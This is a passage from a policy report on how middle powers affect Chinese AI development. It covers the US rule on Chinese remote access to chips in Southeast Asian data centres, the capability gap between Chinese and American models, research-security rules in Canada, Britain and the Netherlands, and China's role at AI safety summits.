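| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The total appears to include all of a data centre's Chinese customers, so two developers with 400 H100s each would together exceed it.

A developer could still do useful work below the threshold. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. They would take about nine months to train the example model in the section on AI law, which needs 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training with 8-bit numbers could shorten this to four or five months. That is slow for a company competing at the frontier and leaves no capacity for failed runs, but 757 chips are plenty for running experiments, training smaller models or serving some users.

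### What the hosts could have done alone

The host governments had the legal power to require most of the same customer checks, because they license businesses, approve buildings and allocate electricity. A national law could have covered more than the American rule, since it could apply to Chinese accelerators as well as American ones.

The main obstacle was that Chinese developers could move to another country. If Malaysia alone had excluded them, Indonesia or Thailand could have taken the business. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, all four countries acting together could have affected roughly 18 percent of China's computing power, but they would all have had to give up the same growing industry at once.

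They had strong reasons not to. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It has approved 117 projects, of which 55 are running. Singapore has about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in more than 70 facilities. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most from the American rule because it gained the most from the building boom. The MBSB analyst, however, expects long-term demand to hold up.

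The United States now holds most of the power to restrict this trade. It can stop the supply of Nvidia chips to every host country at once, so customers can't avoid a ban by moving from Malaysia to Indonesia. It has also threatened host countries that tolerate evasion. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence rules.

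The hosts still have some influence over how the rule works. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to a second National Law Review article (2026). Malaysia's disclosure law could therefore help local companies get chips. Singapore is already asking Washington about "trusted access" for its companies.

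Malaysia's plan depends on American policy because operators will have to declare only accelerators that are subject to US export controls. If the US relaxed those controls, as it did with Nvidia's H20, the Malaysian requirement would cover fewer chips. A law that covered all powerful accelerators would stay useful for longer and give Malaysia information it could use for its own purposes.

A host could also make access to computing power depend on safety. For example, it could require a developer renting thousands of chips to agree to independent tests of the resulting model. Neither Malaysia's plans nor the American rule includes such a condition. Like the equipment controls, the American rule could affect training at level 4 only by limiting how much computing power a developer has.

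### How developers can avoid the controls

Shell customers are the most obvious problem. A Chinese developer can rent through a new company in Singapore whose registered owner is a local resident, or through a reseller with many other customers. The American rule covers indirect ownership and access, but a supplier in California has to rely on the data centre's records, and the data centre may have to rely on the reseller. Local authorities are better placed to check because they can inspect company registers, bank records and buildings.

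Developers can also split their work between sites. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten companies would have 7,000 in total, and each site would stay below the threshold as long as it had no other large Chinese customer. The rule counts sites together if they share workloads over a network, which should catch most large training runs because the chips in a run exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions is easier to split, since each site can handle its own requests. An investigator would need to see several companies' contracts to notice that the same developer was renting from all of them.

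A Chinese developer that rents in Europe instead of Malaysia avoids the five-country licence, but the worldwide control still applies. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese developer could in principle rent there. The US government would find it easier to monitor those facilities, and it could close that gap later. Some developers tried to secure capacity before the rule arrived, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Those contracts may continue until February, or longer if BIS grants the licences.

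The remaining alternative is Chinese chips, which are too scarce to replace the lost capacity soon. But a developer that adapts its software to Huawei's processors will have less reason to return to Nvidia's. Host governments would then lose both the business and any chance to attach conditions to it.

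## Whether limited computing power has slowed Chinese models

Controls on machines, memory and rented chips can slow Chinese models only by leaving their developers short of computing power. Those developers are short of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. If the shortage is slowing Chinese developers, their models should be falling further behind American ones, being trained with fewer operations or coming out late, or the companies should be rationing access. Chinese training runs are small, but the gap in ability between Chinese and American models has stayed at several months without a clear trend.

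### The gap behind American models

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it calculates the gap as the time since the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. This gap averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Meta and other American companies also publish weights, but the highest-scoring open models of early 2026 were Chinese.

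Epoch's method favors the trailing model. Epoch resamples the test results many times and counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the 2026 gap would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On scores alone, it was at least five months behind when Moonshot released it in April 2026.

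Epoch AI found a larger gap when it compared Chinese models directly with American ones. Between 2023 and late 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average is higher partly because the test was stricter, and probably also because the lagging group no longer included Meta's open models.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and on the network attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing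 conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for cyber capabilities from October 2026, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3.

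| Measured by | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, V4-Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
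| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The cyber gap may have narrowed and then widened again during 2026, but AISI and Epoch used different tests, which could explain the apparent change.

Some analysts think Kimi K3 made all these estimates out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at writing the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* K3 did much worse on cyber, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though CAISI based its K3 estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 is probably close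 to the frontier in some skills and months behind in others.

Public tests may also overstate how good open models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give CAISI's estimate of eight. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make an open model score lower than it should. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so public comparisons can't include them.

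### Training runs, delays and service

Epoch's tables include estimates of how many computing operations developers used to train each model. The estimates for GPT-5 and for Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's xAI, are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133.1 |
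| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | none |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with less than half the operations that OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Chinese training runs are growing (V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as V3) but remain much smaller than American ones.

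However, the amount of computation in a training run is a poor guide to how well the model performs. Training Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3.2, and Grok 4 scored only one point higher, although it came out five months earlier. Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek gained 13 points with about a quarter more computation. The final run is also only a small part of the computation needed to develop a model. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more on experiments, so a shortage could lead developers to test fewer ideas, which outsiders wouldn't see.

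Delays are harder to attribute to limited computing power. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, but American defences against distillation were already slowing its work. DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, though it released several improved models in between and had a very small staff.

Epoch AI quotes Z.ai's Tang Jie as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He doesn't mention chips there, and as the head of a company that raises money for research, he has a reason to stress how much remains to be done. The account of Moonshot's dependence on overseas computing power is more specific, but it comes from an anonymous source, not the company.

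A chip shortage can affect inference without affecting training, because a developer can keep its best chips for training and limit how much its customers use. Inference is also easier than training to move to other sites or weaker chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training because the software for domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented. A developer can also publish its model's weights and let other companies supply the chips for inference.

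DeepSeek's prices show little sign of a shortage of computing power. AISI estimates that one long network attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised price, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A company short of inference capacity would normally charge more, but it might instead accept losses to win customers or impose limits that don't appear in the price.

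### How developers keep up with fewer chips

Better methods are one explanation. DeepSeek has published techniques that reduce the memory a model needs and the cost of training it to reason. A shortage of chips may encourage such work, but American companies can read the same papers and have more chips to test their own ideas. Epoch AI therefore doubts that new algorithms favour the companies with less computing power.

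Reproducing an advance is also easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training computation. But a follower still needs time to work out the method and train its own model. If training takes three months, a four-month gap is near the minimum, and extra chips could do little to shorten it except speed up the training.

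Distillation probably helps more, because it lets developers with fewer chips benefit from the computing power that went into a stronger model. Epoch reports that when developers trained smaller Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's answers, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3 percent. The smallest version scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent on a hard science test, where R1 scored 71.5 percent. Distillation can therefore copy a narrow skill with little computing power, but broad knowledge is harder to fit into a small model.

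About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distil R1, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses, on thin evidence, that distillation makes up for much but not all of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Accusations that particular models were distilled are often unproven. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond.

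Finally, some Chinese developers use more chips than the rules were meant to allow, by renting them abroad or buying smuggled ones. Tighter controls might achieve little if better algorithms explain the small gap, but the November 2026 rule could widen it if rented chips are the reason.

### What more chips would have allowed

A small gap does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese models should be compared with the ones their developers would have built if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

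Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would reach the same level 2.1 years later (log 10 / log 3). If distillation made its computing power go four times as far, its rival would have only 2.5 times as much effective computing power, and the delay would be ten months. With twice as many chips as well, the delay would fall to about two and a half months. In this example, a shortage that halved the developer's chip supply would delay it by more than seven months, even though it was never more than ten months behind.

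The assumed rates are illustrative, and different rates would change the answer a great deal. The calculation also ignores other causes of delay, such as a lack of experienced researchers or good data. Supporters of controls can't simply assume that Chinese models would have been much better without the controls, because no observed gap, however small, could disprove that.

The early record is a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first American rules. The November rule offers a better test. If Moonshot, which prefers overseas computing power, falls behind Chinese developers with more capacity at home, that would be good evidence that chips matter, provided that restrictions on distillation affect both groups equally.

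### Did the controls push China towards open models?

American restrictions may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that uncertain access to foreign technology made open models and efficient methods more valuable in China. If they are right, the controls helped create the downloadable models that other governments now find hard to restrict.

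Their main evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are programmers' own copies of a project, in the weeks around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. They also compared these projects with other software, so a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub is unlikely to explain the result.

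The study does not reliably identify who made the copies, because it infers their country from the hour of the day. It attributes every copy made from hour 0 through hour 17, three-quarters of the day, to China. If the hours are in Universal Time, the "Chinese" group includes copies made during the European working day and the New York morning.

The timing is also a problem. The five weeks after the December 2024 event include the release of DeepSeek-V3, which gave programmers a reason to copy language-model projects regardless of what the US government had done. One of the 2022 events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly supports American chipmaking, and its window overlaps with the one for the October export controls. In any case, forks measure interest in using open software, which is weak evidence of why a company publishes its weights.

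Jin and colleagues also find that Chinese researchers published more papers on efficient AI, relative to Americans, after the 2022 controls. But their chart compares numbers of contributions, not shares of each country's total. Suppose each country produced 1,000 contributions, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's total doubled and the proportion stayed the same, China would lead by 100 efficiency contributions without having changed its priorities. The data also start in 2022, so only three quarters show the trend before the controls.

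The paper describes an association but does not claim that the controls caused the change, which has other good explanations. China's five-year plan was promoting open source in 2021, before the main chip controls. After R1's success, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. And Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship in 2026, when restrictions were tighter than ever.

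The effect on efficiency is easier to believe, because a company with few chips has an obvious reason to use them well. But companies with plenty of chips also want to cut costs. The Stanford AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in just under two years from late 2022.

### How much credit belongs to middle powers

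Dividing the credit for limiting China's computing power between American rules and middle powers is guesswork, but the chip figures in the sixth section allow a rough calculation for 2026. Without American rules, Chinese developers might have bought a tenth of Nvidia's output, equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Unlimited high-bandwidth memory, which an American rule keeps from them, could have added the equivalent of at most 1.5 million more. Dutch EUV machines would have added another 0.9 million if they had doubled the speed of every Huawei chip. The Dutch refusal to sell those machines would then account for 19 percent of the missing computing power. The Dutch share would be 13 percent if Chinese developers had bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, and 25 percent if they had bought a twentieth.

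These percentages are probably too high, since much of the speed gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips has other causes. The Dutch also acted after the United States persuaded them to, so the share due to an independent Dutch decision could be close to zero. Japan's controls had too small an effect to include, and Korean companies withheld memory because of an American rule.

The percentages also don't account for interactions between the controls. The Dutch refusal matters much more while the United States blocks Nvidia sales. If Chinese developers could buy Nvidia chips freely, few would depend on Huawei, and the refusal would hardly affect them.

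Other middle powers have given Chinese developers access to more computing power. Before the November rule, data centres in Southeast Asia were on course to provide about 18 percent of China's computing power by the end of 2026. It is therefore uncertain whether middle powers as a group have reduced Chinese developers' computing power.

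## Restricting research collaboration with Chinese AI institutions

Universities in middle powers train some of the people who work in Chinese AI, and they publish ideas that Chinese developers can use. Several governments now limit this exchange through research security rules, which screen partners, funding and visas for national security risks. Officials wrote most of these rules with weapons and espionage in mind, so the rules are poorly suited to frontier AI developers.

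### From advice to export licences

The mildest tool is guidance. The Netherlands has national guidelines and a help desk for universities that are unsure about a foreign partner, but the university still makes the decision. Disclosure rules are stricter and require researchers to describe their partners, and the risks, to whoever funds the work. A funding ban denies public money to projects with a listed institution but leaves researchers free to work with it using other funds. Visa screening can keep a person out of a laboratory.

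Export licensing rules for knowledge can cover the most research, because they also apply to privately funded work. They may require a licence to email a design to a colleague abroad, just as they would to ship a machine. Australia's defence trade controls work this way. In Britain, the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* warns exchange students that export control law may apply to them. These laws usually exempt published results and basic research, which make up much of what university AI researchers produce.

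### Canada's funding ban

Canada's ban has applied to new federal funding rounds since 1 May 2024. Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), a project is ineligible for a grant only if it aims to advance a technology on a list of sensitive areas and someone working on it has a current tie to an institution on a second list. A tie can be a job, an appointment, research done at the institution, or money and equipment received from it.

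Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* confirms that AI is on the first list. Research that only uses AI isn't covered. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a social scientist who sorts data with AI. The policy doesn't apply to her unless she makes advances in AI along the way, in which case she has to tell her funder.

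The next table applies the policy to a federally funded project on better ways to train AI models, using the January 2024 list of institutions.

| Person | Result |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student with a first degree from Harbin Institute of Technology and no remaining ties | Can join |
| Visiting researcher still employed by Beihang University | Must give up the job or stay off the project |
| Professor at Tsinghua University | Can join, since Tsinghua isn't listed |
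| Engineer at Alibaba | Can join under this policy, since it lists no companies |
| Former team member who has since moved to Beihang | Must stop work on the project, but can be an author for earlier contributions |

The same Canadian professor could also work with a Beihang colleague on an unrelated project, as long as that colleague had no part in the sensitive one. The policy doesn't cover scholarships or fellowships.

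Researchers named in an application sign a statement that they comply. Twice a year the funders check small random samples of the grants they have awarded. Anyone who gave false information may have to repay the money and can permanently lose access to federal funding.

### Who is on Canada's list

Of the 103 institutions in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), 85 are Chinese, 12 Iranian and 6 Russian. Most of the Chinese ones are military or police academies. The list also includes civilian institutions with strong computing research, such as Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology.

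The list omits Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities, which matter more to some of the frontier developers. Z.ai grew out of a Tsinghua research group, Moonshot's founder studied at Tsinghua, and DeepSeek's founder graduated from Zhejiang. The education of a few founders is weak evidence of where hundreds of engineers trained, and some of those engineers presumably came from listed universities. But the policy ignores past ties, so it wouldn't affect those engineers either.

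Officials deliberately left companies off the list. According to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), they first wanted to learn how naming universities would affect Canada's foreign relations. They also expected that publishing the list might push foreign governments to work through institutions that weren't on it. The department keeps most of its criteria secret for a similar reason.

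Canada's list looks more independent of Washington than the equipment controls do. Only 33 of the 103 institutions were also on the US Entity List, and 16 were on a Defense Department list. But Canada exchanges threat information with its allies, so American intelligence may still have influenced some of the choices.

### How many projects Canada refused

The Government of Canada promised to release the first results of its funding ban in late 2025. In July 2026, its index of annual reports still ended with the year to March 2024, which was before the ban began.

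Canada has published results for an older set of rules, the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships. They apply when a company is a partner in certain federally funded projects, so Canada is more likely to use them to stop joint research with Alibaba or Huawei. Applicants fill in a form about the research, the partner and how they would reduce the risks. The funder sends worrying cases to Public Safety Canada, which has the intelligence agencies assess them. The figures below come from the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*.

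| | July 2021 to March 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,739 | 1,140 |
| Refused on security grounds | 32 (1.8%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Refused on scientific merit | 567 (33%) | 364 (32%) |

Refusals also became rarer among the cases that went to the security agencies. During the pilot phase, 68 percent of those partnerships looked as if they could pose a risk that no safeguard would fix. In the year to March 2024, the figure was 17 percent (4 of 24). Part of the drop came from adding a biomedical programme, which supplied 10 of the 24 cases and none of the refusals. In the original programme, the figure was 29 percent (4 of 14), still much lower than in the pilot, though 14 cases are too few to establish a trend.

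Researchers may have learned to avoid risky partners before applying. The share of applicants who correctly identified their project's risks rose from 47 to 65 percent, which is consistent with this. If so, the guidelines had an effect that the number of refusals doesn't capture, and some researchers may also have dropped harmless partners. The published totals cover all sensitive fields and countries, so they don't show how many refusals involved Chinese AI.

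### Britain's certificates

Canada looks at a researcher's employer, whereas the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme uses nationality to decide who must apply. Chinese citizens need a certificate before they start postgraduate study or research in certain subjects, while citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and all EU members, are exempt. Applicants list their past studies, jobs, publications, funders and two referees, and describe what they will work on. They must apply again if their supervisor or the content of their project changes.

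Whether an AI course requires a certificate depends on the subject code that the university gives it. According to a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament, the scheme is meant to keep universities from passing on knowledge about advanced conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. An official who followed that purpose strictly would have little reason to refuse a student who wanted to improve chatbots.

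Some people are exempt from the check. A Chinese researcher employed in Britain on a Global Talent visa doesn't need a certificate for that job, and neither does someone with permanent residence. A dual citizen can use a passport from an exempt country. The Global Talent exemption could allow the most accomplished AI researchers, whom a frontier developer would most like to hire, to go unchecked.

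When a member of parliament asked how many Chinese applicants had been refused from 2020 to 2023, the British government answered that it doesn't publish decisions by country because the scheme treats all countries alike. It publishes totals for the whole scheme, but these can't show whether the checks have reduced Chinese AI research in Britain.

Times Higher Education reported that some checks under the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme took as long as six months and that applicants, most of them from China and India, risked losing scholarships and PhD funding. Waits seem to have shortened since then. In Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), the minister Chris Elmore said officials had processed 98 percent of the past year's applications within 30 working days. The remaining 2 percent may include the most sensitive projects, since complex cases take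 longest.

### Why the Dutch plan stalled

The Dutch government drafted a broader screening law but found that it couldn't implement it. The bill, published in April 2025, named AI among the highest-risk fields, along with nuclear, quantum and chip technology, according to Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*. Universities would have identified the parts of their organisation where people handled sensitive knowledge, and anyone who wanted to work there would have needed clearance.

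On 11 June 2026, the minister responsible for science told parliament that this version was not feasible. Her or his department's letter, Rijksoverheid's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), gives several reasons:

- The government couldn't define the sensitive areas sharply enough, so officials might have had to screen far more people than necessary.
- The coalition wanted to screen only people from outside the EU, but that limit would not survive a legal challenge.
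- Universities would have had to publish which of their units required screening, which would have told foreign intelligence services where to look.
- The state lacked enough experts who understood both the latest science and the security risks.

The second problem affects any EU country that wants to copy the British scheme. A government that can't select by nationality has to screen its own citizens too or find another way to limit how many people it screens.

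The minister also saw a limit on what one country can do, because Dutch universities work closely with partners in neighbouring countries and with companies. If those partners don't screen their staff, the same knowledge can leave through them. The government is studying a narrower scheme and alternatives, and promised parliament an update after the summer. Until a law passes, the strictest Dutch checks are those that enforce sanctions on North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia, and they don't apply to China.

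### Could the rules slow a frontier developer?

Research rules could affect level 4, the training and release of frontier models, only if they deprived a developer of people or ideas it couldn't get elsewhere. The rules now in force seem unlikely to do either.

Ideas are hard to restrict. A Canadian team normally can't add a Beihang researcher as co-author of a paper from a covered grant, but staff at Beihang and DeepSeek can read the paper the day it appears. Other companies didn't need a joint project with OpenAI to develop reasoning models after it did. Collaborators do share things that papers leave out, such as failed experiments and practical tricks, so ending collaboration may deprive the Chinese side of some useful knowledge. But in frontier AI, companies hold much of this knowledge, and research rules for universities don't apply to them.

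Visa screening could in principle deprive Chinese developers of researchers, but a student whom Britain refuses may study in another country or stay in China. The British and Canadian rules also do not stop a graduate from joining Moonshot immediately after finishing a doctorate.

Refusing students can help Chinese developers if enough of those students would have stayed abroad. Suppose 100 Chinese students apply for AI doctorates in a middle power, and 60 of them would take jobs there afterwards. If the government refuses all 100 and they remain in China, Chinese developers can recruit from 60 more people. The other 40 would have returned anyway, and they now train at home, perhaps less well. The refusal hurts the developers only if the training lost by the 40 matters more than the 60 additional potential recruits. A government that wants to slow Chinese AI needs to know how many graduates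 stay before it tightens its visas. If most of them leave, refusing students could hurt Chinese developers.

### Measuring the effect on joint research

A fall in joint papers with Chinese authors would not by itself show that a restriction had worked. The pandemic stopped travel, American policy made some researchers more cautious, and China changed its own rules and priorities. Papers also appear months or years after the research, so a ban imposed in 2024 would reduce the number of joint papers only after a delay.

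Canada's list allows a better test because it covers only some Chinese universities. Researchers could count Canadian AI papers with listed and unlisted universities before and after May 2024. The pandemic and China's national policies would have affected both groups in similar ways. Researchers should leave out the 33 institutions on the US Entity List, since American rules might explain any change there.

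For example, suppose there are 100 joint papers a year with listed universities and 100 with unlisted ones, and these later fall to 60 and 90. Judging by the unlisted group, papers with listed universities would have fallen to 90 even without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a drop of one-third (from 90 to 60).

This estimate is too high if Canadian researchers changed partners. If 10 of the 90 papers replaced work with a listed university, the count would have fallen to 80 without them, and the rule would have reduced work with listed universities by a quarter. Total joint research would have fallen by only 10 papers because of the rule, since the other 10 moved to unlisted universities. Canadian officials warned of something similar, that foreign governments might turn to unlisted institutions. The move from Beihang to Tsinghua may still be an improvement for a security agency,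 but it does very little to slow Chinese AI.

### Costs, suspicion and the security case

The clearest drawback is delay. In the year to March 2024, Canada's main science funder met its own deadlines for 74 percent of partnership applications that didn't need a security assessment, but for only 14 percent of those that did. The assessment adds about ten weeks. Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence* reports that an expert panel found rules differ across the country, which creates extra paperwork for researchers with several funders. The Dutch government gave its universities €17.6 million to help protect sensitive work, and acknowledged that this covered only part of the cost.

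Safety research could suffer too, because Canada's policy doesn't exempt it. A project to make AI systems harder to misuse would lose federal funding if it also advanced a listed AI technology and involved a Beihang researcher. A government that wants Chinese developers to adopt better safety methods may not want to discourage that work. It could exempt joint safety tests whose results the partners publish, since a listed university could read those results anyway.

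Researchers of Chinese origin may also come under suspicion. Global News quoted an internal Canadian document that noted the risk that "ethnic communities may be targeted" and recommended careful messaging. The government answers that the policy concerns current affiliations, not origin, and that researchers have time to end an affiliation. That is a real safeguard. The British scheme offers less protection, because Chinese citizens have to apply even if they have never worked for a military university.

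Canada also points to its grant results under the partnership guidelines. In the main programme, the success rate of applicants who identified as visible minorities rose from 59 to 70 percent between the two periods. This is somewhat reassuring, but the category includes many groups besides people of Chinese origin, and the report gives no rate for other applicants. The success rate also excludes researchers who decided not to apply.

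Security agencies would answer that the rules were never meant to slow DeepSeek. Canada's policy describes AI as a dual-use technology, meaning that it has military and surveillance uses as well as civilian ones. The Dutch intelligence services judged in 2025 that the threat from foreign states was as high as before, and the minister cited their assessment in telling parliament that doing nothing was not an option. On this view, one transfer to a weapons laboratory can do more harm than hundreds of ordinary joint papers, so a low refusal rate may mean that the rules are well targeted.

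That is a good argument for keeping military academies out of sensitive projects. It is a weaker argument for a wider ban on working with Chinese AI researchers, which would mostly stop work that has no military partner. The agencies' evidence is largely secret, so universities have to take much of it on trust. Canada's list at least shows them which institutions the government worries about, although the government won't explain why.

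## Inviting China to AI safety summits and scientific dialogues

Some governments that screen Chinese researchers also invite Chinese officials and scientists to discuss the dangers of AI. Britain invited both to its first AI safety summit in 2023. Such talks rely on persuasion, since Chinese developers don't lose customers or access to chips if the talks fail. Governments use them to negotiate declarations. Scientists also hold separate meetings, where they sign statements in their own names and hope that officials and companies will act on them.

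### Britain's invitation to Bletchley

Rishi Sunak's government confirmed China's invitation in September 2023, six weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. The timing was awkward because news had broken a week earlier that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied, according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*.

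Former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. In her letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". But an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), objected to any plan that would let China attend only part of the event.

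Britain gave China a limited role at its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day, and Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also attended. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies to discuss testing models before release, and China did not join the resulting statement. A critic writing for MR Online called this a "shrunken role" and compared it to leaving the Soviet Union out of talks on nuclear energy. But this arrangement let Britain discuss shared risks with China while it arranged access to unreleased American models with closer partners.

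China was one of the 28 countries that supported the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gives companies that build frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. The governments also "encourage" these companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but they set no deadline and created no inspections or penalties. Like the United States and Britain, China accepted a principle but took on no duty to regulate or test anything.

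The summit had one lasting practical result, a scientific report on frontier AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain's statement to Parliament describes the plans for this report, which became the International AI Safety Report. Later meetings of Chinese and Western scientists used it as a starting point.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China's record at the later summits is mixed. It did not join the leaders' session at Seoul in May 2024. It attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign their statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. Z.ai signed separate company commitments at Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, China sent a vice-premier and signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both China and the United States supported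 the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

China signed three broad declarations and did not sign the more specific one. Beijing may be avoiding precise promises about frontier models, or its diplomats may be unwilling to sign a text drafted mostly by American allies. Four summits are too few to tell which explanation is right, but a host that measures success by the number of signatures has an incentive to keep the text vague.

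The summits' focus also moved from safety to growth and access to AI, so governments had to discuss safety elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes a side event in New Delhi where ministers from Singapore and Malaysia joined a discussion of how countries could coordinate on safety. Switzerland, which plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, will have to decide whether to return safety testing to the main agenda and, if so, whether to include China in those sessions.

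### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists began at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Bengio convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The non-profit FAR.AI organised it with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Another non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, now runs the series.

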